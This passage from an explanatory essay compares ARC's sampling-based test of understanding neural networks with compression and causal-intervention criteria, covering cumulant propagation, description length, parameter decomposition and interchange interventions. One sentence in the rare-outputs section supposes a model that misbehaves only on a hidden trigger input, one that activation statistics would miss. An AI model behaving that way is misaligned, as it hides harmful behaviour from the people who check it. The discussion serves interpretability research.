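| Statistics kept for the hidden neurons | Estimate | Error | Runs needed for the same accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means and variances | 0.2381 | +0.0715 | 24 |
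| The same, plus their covariance | 0.1528 | −0.0138 | 645 |
| The same, plus third-order cumulants | 0.1655 | −0.0012 | 90,000 |
| The same, plus fourth-order cumulants | 0.1582 | −0.0085 | 1,700 |

Even with the right covariance, the estimate is too low because |x| − 1 doesn't follow a bell curve. It never falls below −1 and has a long tail on the right. The third-order cumulants measure this lopsidedness, and correcting for them removes most of the error. But adding the fourth-order term makes the estimate worse again, so the third row's high accuracy is partly luck.

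The covariance in the second row is also exact. Keeping only the first term of Wright and colleagues' series would give a covariance of −0.25 instead of −0.159, and an estimate of 0.088, which is worse than ignoring the covariance altogether. The next terms bring the covariance to −0.170, then −0.164, then −0.162. The series converges slowly because the two incoming sums, x and −x, have a correlation of −1.

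### Why width helps

Both difficulties shrink in a wide network with random weights. Each neuron sums many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem the distribution of its incoming sum is close to a bell curve. Different neurons are also weakly correlated. Their covariance is typically about 1/√n at width n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the squares and cubes of the covariance in the later terms of the series are very small.

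Wu and colleagues track statistics up to order K. When the width n is large, their mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Raising K by one therefore divides the error by roughly n, but greatly increases the number of statistics. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

When the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant, the later terms never become small, because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width. For example, if a neuron's incoming sum is standard normal, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 after ReLU, but the true value is 0.341. The algorithm avoids this error by computing the average of ReLU(Z)² directly, and it treats higher powers the same way. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarises the next order's cumulants in which every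 neuron appears in pairs.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm without these adjustments and found that its error stopped falling as the width grew, and that it no longer competed with sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, adjustments like these are what is new since the 2022 version, and ARC found them only because it had made beating sampling its goal. This is some evidence that the test helps guide research, whether or not it measures understanding.

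### What Wu and colleagues proved

The mathematical results concern MLPs with a fixed number of hidden layers and independent random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are standard normal. The aim is a mean squared error of about ε², averaged over networks. Sampling reaches this error with 1/ε² runs, each taking time proportional to n², so the total time is proportional to n²/ε².

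Wu and colleagues prove that the basic form of cumulant propagation reaches the same accuracy as sampling in the same time, up to a constant factor. They also prove that a more efficient form takes time proportional to only n/ε², where n is the network's width, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². This form is faster than sampling by a factor of n. At width 256, the condition on ε² means an accuracy roughly equal to that of 65,000 sampling runs, or better.

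The faster algorithm saves work by storing its statistics compactly. A table of all the third-order cumulants has n³ entries, but in these networks it can be rebuilt from about n² numbers, which the algorithm carries from layer to layer without writing out the table. The same method saves a factor of n at every higher order without changing the final estimate.

Both theorems assume that the activation function is a polynomial, so they don't cover ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs could be extended with more work. The theorems also describe what happens as the width grows without limit, with unspecified constants that can depend on the depth. For any given depth, they guarantee that the faster algorithm beats sampling once the network is wide enough, but not that a width of 256 is enough.

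### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues ran the algorithms on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They used five random networks for each setting and obtained the reference answers from about 17 billion runs.

With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some budgets, they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. By the published FLOP counts, the least demanding version (K = 1) uses less computation than two runs of the network, and K = 2 uses about as much as 700 runs. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points evenly instead of drawing them independently, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only about 1 to 10.

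The advantage over sampling shrank as the networks got deeper. It was a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also did badly in narrow networks, where raising K sometimes increased the error, as it did in the worked example.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the output's variance, is at most

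c(L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. Their measurements roughly fit this. At K = 3, twice as many layers would mean eight times the error, and it would take twice the width to bring it back down. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth at all. Wu and colleagues believe that a method without samples could also achieve this, but nobody yet knows whether one can match sampling on networks whose depth grows along with their width. In ARC's 2026 contest on the same estimation problem, Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, entered an attempt at much deeper networks.

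The results are much less impressive when measured in seconds. On Nvidia's B200 chips, the algorithms still beat sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers but were often slower in deeper ones. They spend most of their time on operations that make up a small share of the FLOPs, which Wu and colleagues wrote in plain, unoptimised Python. The FLOP counts also exclude redundant arithmetic that the existing program does but a better one could skip, so the hundredfold saving applies to a program that nobody had written when the results came out. Wu and colleagues expect that more engineering would close most of the gap, which is plausible because nearly all the necessary arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do well.

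The choice of ReLU seems to matter little, since the algorithms performed similarly with two smooth activation functions, GELU and tanh. For GELU and tanh, the algorithms calculate each neuron's averages by evaluating the activation function at 100 chosen points. Wu and colleagues concede that this is arguably not "sample-free", but the exception is mild because the points are inputs to a known function of one variable, not to the network.

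### Rare outputs

To test small probabilities, Wu and colleagues used 205 random networks of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU in each with the threshold of 3 described earlier. They grouped the results by how rare the event was.

With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times too rare for that many runs to produce reliably, its relative error was below 30%, compared with a typical 1,000% for sampling. The algorithm was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

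One alternative was to sample each threshold neuron's incoming sum, fit a bell curve to it and read the probability off the curve's tail. This was more accurate than counting occurrences, but most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Sampling the third cumulant as well improved the estimate, and calculating that cumulant from the weights instead improved the estimate further. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the shape of the tail, which cumulant propagation measures more accurately than a few thousand runs can.

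This kind of rare event has a probability that is relatively easy to estimate, though. In a wide random network, a sum above 3 lies in the tail of a smooth, nearly bell-shaped distribution, which a few low-order statistics describe well. Those statistics would not reveal a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, because such behaviour might hardly affect the means and covariances of the activations.

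### Training with the estimate

Because the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, it can also be used to train a network. Wu and colleagues did this in a small case of distillation, training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random MLP of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

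To estimate that loss, they treated the two networks as one larger network with a shared input and ran the K = 2 algorithm on it. This gives the means, variances and covariances of both sets of outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B,

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

They then adjusted the student's weights for 256 steps to lower the estimated loss. Ordinary training, with 36 random inputs per step to keep the compute comparable, did slightly better.

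Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that their guarantees apply to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. The second is that the two methods make different kinds of error. Sampling errors point in a new random direction at each step, so they tend to cancel over many steps. Cumulant propagation has no random error, but it can be wrong in the same direction every time, and the student then learns to exploit the mistake.

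ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and each training step would be an inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

### Products of random factors

ARC has applied similar ideas to problems outside neural networks. Each problem in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026) is to estimate the average over x of a product F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x). The c's are random but given to the estimator. As with random networks, the estimator gets no advice.

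A random vector divides space into two half-spaces, and the first problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all k such vectors. This is also the probability that k neurons with random weights all switch on at once. If the k conditions were independent, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ. For two vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, that gives 1/4, but the true probability is 1/3, because a point on the positive side of one vector is likely to be on the positive side of another that points in a similar direction.

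ARC's method begins with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one half-space at a time. The exact product would soon become unmanageable, so after each multiplication the method replaces it with the best polynomial approximation of some low degree. The estimate is the average of the last polynomial. The degree depends on the computation budget. It is 2 in 100 dimensions with as much computation as 10,000 samples would take.

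ARC calls methods like this one and cumulant propagation deduction–projection estimators, because they alternate between an exact step and a simplification. The simplification has to preserve whatever will matter in later steps. Here the remaining factors are random but come from a known distribution, so one can calculate which features of the partial product will most affect the final average and keep only those.

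The second problem is to find the proportion of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", all of which must hold. Each clause is true for 7/8 of assignments, but again the clauses aren't independent when they share variables. For both half-spaces and formulas, ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors.

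The exception is the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s, where the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method is still further behind sampling. The permanent of such a table is the number of ways to choose one 1 from every row without using any column twice. In November 2025 ARC had listed the permanent among the problems it had solved, but for tables of +1s and −1s. It now describes that version as trivial because the terms added to give the permanent are uncorrelated, so the estimator has no correlations to track.

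## The rival view: understanding as a shorter description

A much older idea is that we understand something when we can describe it briefly without losing what matters. Someone who knows that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1 can write out any length of it from that one short rule, and understands it better than someone who has memorised its first thousand digits. The compression criterion applies the same idea to a neural network and its list of weights.

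Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defends the idea as an account of understanding in general, whether of proofs, paintings or people. In one example, a graduate student memorised an entire proof that a system of logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, to be able to write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, they would have lost the rest. An experienced logician remembers much less, perhaps the rules of the system and that the proof goes by induction, and can rebuild the rest.

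By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Having a short description doesn't count as understanding if the person can't generate the information from it.

Wilkenfeld concedes that some compression brings no insight. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a rule for that run saves space without explaining anything. Wilkenfeld replies that people hardly ever store proofs that way, and that the account is about people. This is reasonable for logic students but doesn't help much with neural networks, where a computer usually does the compressing. *Compressing Graphs*, a later philosophical paper, also links understanding to compression but adds a requirement on form, that what a person understands is a compressible graph, which records how the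 facts are connected.

The case for compression is still strong. A description can be shorter than the thing described only if the thing contains some regularity, and each further regularity someone finds lets them shorten the description again. The length therefore measures how much of the structure they have found, without anyone having to choose a test question. Memorised answers worsen the score because storing them makes the description longer, whereas ARC had to add unforeseen questions to its principle so that the advice couldn't simply contain the expected output. Running a network a million times doesn't shorten its description, so nobody can pass by sampling.

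### Measuring a description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is enough. A million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount. A more serious drawback is that no algorithm can compute K(x) in general. A program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but a shorter program might exist.

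Minimum description length is a related but more practical idea. It divides a description into a hypothesis and the details the hypothesis leaves open, and selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest total length. Suppose a biased coin has landed heads 100,000 times in a million tosses.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the remaining details | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
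| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| There were 100,000 heads | about 20 | about 469,000 | about 469,000 |
| A complete list of the tosses | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

About 2⁴⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ sequences have exactly that many heads, so it takes about 469,000 bits to pick out the right one. A complete list of the tosses predicts every toss correctly, but it is no shorter than the data.

Nearly all of those 469,000 bits are noise. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with Kolmogorov complexity, which combines meaningful structure and randomness in one number. A random string gets the highest possible score, although the only interesting thing about it is that it's random.

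Kolmogorov himself proposed separating the two, and the length of the structural part is now called sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) gives a formal definition. Take a set S of strings that includes x, such as all sequences with 100,000 heads. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of it takes at most log₂|S| more. S is an acceptable model of x if this two-part description is nearly as short as the best one:

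K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among the acceptable sets. For the coin tosses, it is about 20 bits plus a short program. For a random string it is close to zero, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out, because there is no structure to describe. A million zeros also have a low sophistication, since the whole description is short. A high score requires a great deal of structure that can't be summarised any further, which is what one would expect of a large trained network.

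### Describing activations and weights

Interpretability researchers have applied description length to sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a recognisable concept. They have usually preferred autoencoders that are accurate and sparse, meaning few features are active at a time.

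Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggested counting bits instead. Imagine sending the activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, you send its place in the dictionary and its strength. With L active features, a dictionary of D entries and B bits for each strength, the message takes about

L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model, L is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7. Its description therefore takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. This comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

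Counting bits also shows why sparsity shouldn't be pursued for its own sake. The sparsest possible dictionary would have one entry for every text the model could read, so exactly one feature would be active for each text. For texts of 128 tokens, the number of entries would have 602 digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw a milder form of this in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set, while the least sparse learned dots and fragments. The shortest descriptions used pen strokes, which many digits share.

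A more subtle case is a dictionary that wastes entries on combinations of concepts. Suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. With one feature for each, an average of 0.20 features are active, and it takes 0.94 bits to record which. Adding a third feature for "both at once" lowers the average to 0.19, so a preference for sparsity favours it, but recording the active features then takes 0.95 bits. If the concepts nearly always occurred together, the third feature would save bits.

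Describing a network's activations shows what the network represents, but not how its weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition breaks up the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) started from minimum description length and trained a set of components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it needed a lot of computing resources because every component was as large as the network itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the components with rank-one pieces, each of which is a table made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. A 768 by 3,072 table has 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of that size can be specified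 by a column and a row with 3,840 numbers in total.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to decompose a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that are ever used. On average, 205 of these matter at each position in a text.

The full set of pieces may be no shorter a description than the original weights. The 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, and the original matrices contain 28 million. The description is shorter on each input, where 205 pieces contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers.

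The shorter description is also less accurate. The original model's loss, or average prediction error, is 2.71. Using only the pieces marked as necessary for each input raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. That is a large drop in ability for a description that is supposed to keep what matters.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a way to cheat, which is to invent a separate piece for each text in the training data that produces the right output on that text alone. Each text would then need only one piece, but the pieces would not help explain how the network works. To exclude this, they require that removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces leaves the output unchanged, even when an adversary chooses the combination. Their decomposition meets this requirement only in part. The divergence between the reduced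 model's predictions and the original's was 0.8 when the adversary searched for 20 steps, and 40 when it searched for 320. They don't think perfect robustness is necessary, or even desirable, but they expected much more robustness to be achievable.

They also acknowledge a deeper problem. They want a short description of the computation, and a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for that. Nobody has a good general measure of how simple a computation is.

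Larger models have been harder. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. To test whether a piece had a recognisable role, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five examples of text, four that activated the piece and one that belonged to another piece. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen, the language model succeeded 57% of the time with their pieces and 22% of the time with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

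Cao and colleagues got this improvement by tying every piece to a feature in the activations. They dropped the requirement about removing pieces in any combination because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their pieces are clearly easier to recognise, but dropping the requirement removed the safeguard against a lookup table, and a high score from the judge doesn't replace that safeguard.

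### Surprise accounting

ARC has its own version of the compression criterion. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, measures an explanation by how surprising the behaviour remains once we have it, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits. An explanation costs one bit whenever it relies on something that could equally well have gone the other way.

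ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two similar-looking halves, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates seem to be arranged at random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
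| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss and takes one bit to describe. An OR gate is true for three quarters of random inputs, so once we know the final gate is an OR, each TRUE takes only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly shortens the total description, since it takes 15 bits to describe and saves about 15. It becomes useful in the last row, where the two patterns together make one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other. The final gate then always outputs TRUE, because "A or not A" is always true.

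ARC had built the circuit, so it knew that a better explanation was unlikely. It chose one half at random and made the other half its opposite, which fixed 23 two-way choices. Selecting one possibility out of 2²³ is 23 bits of optimisation, exactly the total surprise of the best explanation. ARC uses this comparison to define full understanding in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks. Someone fully understands a network when they have a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A lookup table can meet this standard for a network that has memorised unrelated facts, if no explanation has a lower total surprise.

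The shortest description of the circuit's behaviour is "always TRUE", but this doesn't explain why these particular gates behave that way. Surprise accounting takes the gates into account, so it comes closer to what most people mean by an explanation.

But the number of bits depends on what else the circuit might have been. The final OR gate costs one bit if the only alternative was an AND. If the designer could have used any of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, it costs four. For a trained network, it is much less clear what the alternatives were, or how many bits of optimisation training applied. (The length of the weights is an upper limit on the second figure, but probably a loose one.)

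### Compression as a route to cheap estimates

ARC also hopes to use compression to pass its own test. The matching sampling principle requires advice about a network's structure, and Winer writes that ARC's best guess is to convey that structure through some form of compression.

Suppose only one in a million possible settings of the weights gives a network some strange property. A program could list all the settings that have the property, and we could identify our network by its position in that list. Since the list is a million times shorter than the list of all settings, the position takes about 20 fewer bits to write down. So a network with a strange property always has a lower Kolmogorov complexity, apart from the few bits needed to define the property. This fits the no-coincidence principle, with compressibility as the structure.

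The program in this argument has to search every possible setting of the weights, which would take longer than the age of the universe even for the small MLPs. ARC is therefore more interested in versions of complexity and sophistication that limit the program's running time.

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program can reproduce the network, but only by repeating the whole of training. Winer suggests that the advice could be a series of programs that starts with this one, with each later program longer but faster than the one before.

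The hope is that such descriptions would turn hard cases into typical ones. Sophistication treats an unusual string as a typical member of an unusual set. Advice might similarly describe a trained network's weights, which seem unusual, as a typical draw from some other distribution. Cumulant propagation already works well on typical draws from a normal distribution, so an estimator built for the new distribution might work well on typical draws from that one. Winer calls this part of ARC's programme half-baked.

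The structure also may not always be visible in the finished weights. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network like this, studying its weights would be hopeless. A simpler obstacle would be a network that put its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, before using them. A pattern in the function's output wouldn't give us a quick way to generate the original weights. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. That might work for a network whose training ARC can observe from the start, but it means giving up on understanding a network from its weights alone.

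### Where the two criteria disagree

The short program that trains AlphaZero is a highly compressed description of the network, but someone who has only that program would struggle to predict how often the network will win from a given position. They would have to train it first and then play the games. The program seems to be an excellent description by the compression criterion, but it provides almost no understanding by ARC's.

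A defender of compression can answer with Wilkenfeld's definition, which requires the ability to generate the useful information. A program that takes too long to run doesn't give us that ability. Requiring the program to finish within some time limit excludes such cases, but still isn't enough. Suppose a short program printed AlphaZero's weights in a second. We would have the weights, which ARC's estimator is given from the start, but would know no more about how the network plays. To help with prediction, the description has to make the network's behaviour quick to work out, and a criterion that requires this is already close to ARC's.

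The two views disagree in the opposite direction on wide random MLPs. The weights are independent random numbers, so no description of them is much shorter than a full list. Yet cumulant propagation can estimate the network's mean output with far less computation than sampling. If understanding required a shorter description of the weights, this would count as prediction without understanding.

A better reply uses sophistication. The structural description of a random MLP is one sentence giving the layout and the distribution of the weights, and everything else is noise. On this view, we understand such a network because there is so little to understand. The reply is partly right, since cumulant propagation works only because the weights are typical of that distribution. But two random MLPs with the same structural description have different mean outputs. Cumulant propagation tells them apart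 using the individual weights, which the description leaves out as noise, so a compression measure of understanding does not count this knowledge.

Taken literally, surprise accounting also has the odd result that fully understanding a random MLP's mean output is easier than matching sampling, although ARC says that full understanding is generally harder. No optimisation went into the network's behaviour, so a mean output within the normal range is not surprising. Someone could therefore fully understand the mean output before seriously trying to estimate it, whereas matching sampling required a specially adapted form of cumulant propagation. The definition is more useful for trained networks, where there is something to explain.

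For those networks, compression can show when to stop looking for a better explanation, unlike the sampling test. Once the total surprise is down to the amount of optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, whereas an estimator that beats sampling might still have missed most of a network's structure. But anyone can measure an estimator's error and count its FLOPs, while Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication are uncomputable, and their practical substitutes depend on choices such as which pieces to count.

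The sampling test also requires a description from which the model's output can be calculated, and current decompositions don't provide one. Bushnaq and colleagues used their pieces to draw graphs of how information flows through the language model on particular texts, for example when it chooses between "his" and "her". These graphs are short and fairly easy to follow, but they record only how strongly one piece influences another, so nobody can calculate the model's output from them without running the model again.

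## The rival view: understanding as knowing what interventions do

The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew imply that if one piece strongly influences another, altering the first should alter the second. This can be tested, even though the graphs can't be used in place of the language model. The causal criterion makes this the test of understanding. It counts an explanation of a network as right when changing the parts the explanation names changes the output as predicted.

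A bank might use a network to decide on loans. Suppose an analyst estimates from the weights that the network will approve 31% of applicants, and the figure is exactly right. The bank still doesn't know whether the network relies on income or on postcode. If engineers delete the neurons that seem to encode the postcode, the approval rate might stay at 31% or fall to zero, and the estimate gives no reason to expect either. Anyone who wants to repair a network needs to know which parts affect its decisions.

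Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, since we have its weights. We lack a simpler account that people can follow and that stays true to the details. The danger is a "just-so" story that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the network works. Interventions guard against this, and they are far easier to carry out on networks than on brains or economies, because researchers can measure and set every activation exactly.

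Being able to control a network isn't enough to show that we understand it, though. Adding a fixed set of numbers to a language model's activations can steer what it writes, but it may also push the activations to values that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues accept that such experiments can show how to control a network's reasoning without uncovering how it reasons. They prefer a test that uses only activations from real inputs.

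### Swapping activations between inputs

A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate part of the network, and changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The usual way to check this is an interchange intervention. This procedure runs the network on a "source" input s and records the activations of one part. It then runs the network on a "base" input b, but replaces that part's activations with the recorded ones. Finally, it makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

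Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match:

IIA = E[1{N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)}].

N(b ← s) is the network's output on b after the swap, A(b ← s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and 1{…} equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The average is over a stated distribution of swaps.

For a small example, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues use, take a network with four input bits a, b, c and d. It should output 1 if the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) are both equal or both unequal, and 0 otherwise. Its first layer has four neurons:

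ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c).

The first two add up to |a − b|, which is 0 if a equals b and 1 if it doesn't. The other two do the same for c and d. A second layer computes the absolute difference between the two sums in the same way, and the output is 1 minus that difference.

The obvious hypothesis is that the network works out whether a equals b and whether c equals d, then checks whether the two answers agree. To test this, we match the first answer to the first two neurons. On the base input (0, 0, 0, 1), a equals b but c doesn't equal d, so the output is 0. On the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), a doesn't equal b. Copying the first two neurons' activations from source to base changes |a − b| from 0 to 1, which matches |c − d|, so the network outputs 1. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first answer from "equal" to "unequal", which agrees with the second answer,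 so the algorithm also outputs 1. The two outputs match for all 256 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 100%.

A rival algorithm compares a with c and b with d, then checks whether the two answers agree. It gives the right output on all 16 inputs, because both algorithms amount to checking whether the number of 1s is even. But if we match "a equals c" to the first two neurons, the IIA is only 50%. No other choice of hidden neurons would make it 100%, because the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) leave every hidden neuron in the same state. Swapping in values from the same source input must therefore give the same output for both, but in the rival algorithm the outputs differ.

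An estimate of the average can't separate these two explanations. On random bits, the expected output is 1/2 under either.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that puts the variable in a few of the new coordinates, and makes the swap there. Results on real language models are mixed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on a shared benchmark. For a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition, the method reached an IIA of 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, it reached 77% on average and 91% in the best layer.

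A low score is hard to interpret because the model may not use the proposed algorithm, or may use it somewhere the researchers didn't look. The researchers also have to think of the algorithm before they can test for it, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* concedes that testing the wrong hypotheses can miss the structure that is there.

### Causal scrubbing

Some explanations mainly concern what doesn't matter in a network. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test them. Researchers had usually tested whether a part mattered by setting its activations to zero or to their average, which can put the network in a state it never normally enters. Redwood instead replaced the activations with those from another input, chosen at random. The values stay typical but no longer carry information about the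 current input.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one part checks whether the first exceeds 3, another checks whether the second does, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), we can replace the first part's activations with those from (8, 0, 4), because 8 also exceeds 3. Any part that deals with the third number can take its activations from any input. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

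Redwood Research tried this on a small model that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A score of 0% meant guesses unrelated to the right answers, and 100% meant the performance of the intact model. Less detailed versions of the explanation kept 84% and 88% of the performance, and the most detailed kept 72%. The team also studied how a two-layer language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in its input. The standard account of the mechanism kept only 35%, and a version with several additions kept 86%.

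Causal scrubbing draws heavily on ARC's work on heuristic arguments. ARC's estimators treat quantities as unrelated unless the advice includes a relation between them, and causal scrubbing makes them unrelated unless the hypothesis includes one. For example, the earlier network that outputs |x| − 1 when this is positive has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an expected output of 0.167. Taking the second neuron's activation from a different random input makes the two neurons independent and raises the expected output to 0.256. Cumulant propagation without the covariance gave 0.238, which is a poor estimate for the intact network but a fair one for the scrubbed network.

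Causal scrubbing can also pass bad explanations. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. An explanation that omits the parts of the network that suppress a behaviour can look more complete than it is. It is also unclear exactly how to interpret the scores. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they were confused about whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some gaps. The results were part of the reason the team gave up interpretability research.

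### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear maps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some features of language models don't seem to have a linear form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if only realistic inputs supply the swapped values and five assumptions hold:

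1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Since a layer's activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and work out the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the combined values usually match no real input. The map can therefore translate them into whatever activations lead to the algorithm's answer, and by the third assumption such activations exist. The map does the algorithm's work, much as ARC's first draft let the advice contain the answer. (The four-bit network resists the rival algorithm because it breaks the second assumption. Two different inputs leave its hidden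 neurons in the same state.)

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% with an MLP whose weights were still random.

They also used Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the proposed algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size, even though untrained models can't do the task. In the largest model, the IIA stayed close to perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With linear maps, the IIA rose roughly in line with the model's ability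 to do the task.

This is strong evidence that a high IIA means little unless we know what the map could have achieved by itself. But not every algorithm fit in practice. One that copied the first object before doing anything else stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small. The perfect scores on language models also depended on the test sentences using names from the map's training data. With new names, the IIA was low.

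Sutter and colleagues suggest that explanations should have to generalise in this way, and that linear maps may be advisable where there is reason to think a feature is linear. Their results fit the second suggestion, but they admit they can't justify it formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, which would mean using the compression criterion to choose between maps. Researchers who trained small networks to detect concepts in activations faced the same trade-off years earlier and never settled it.

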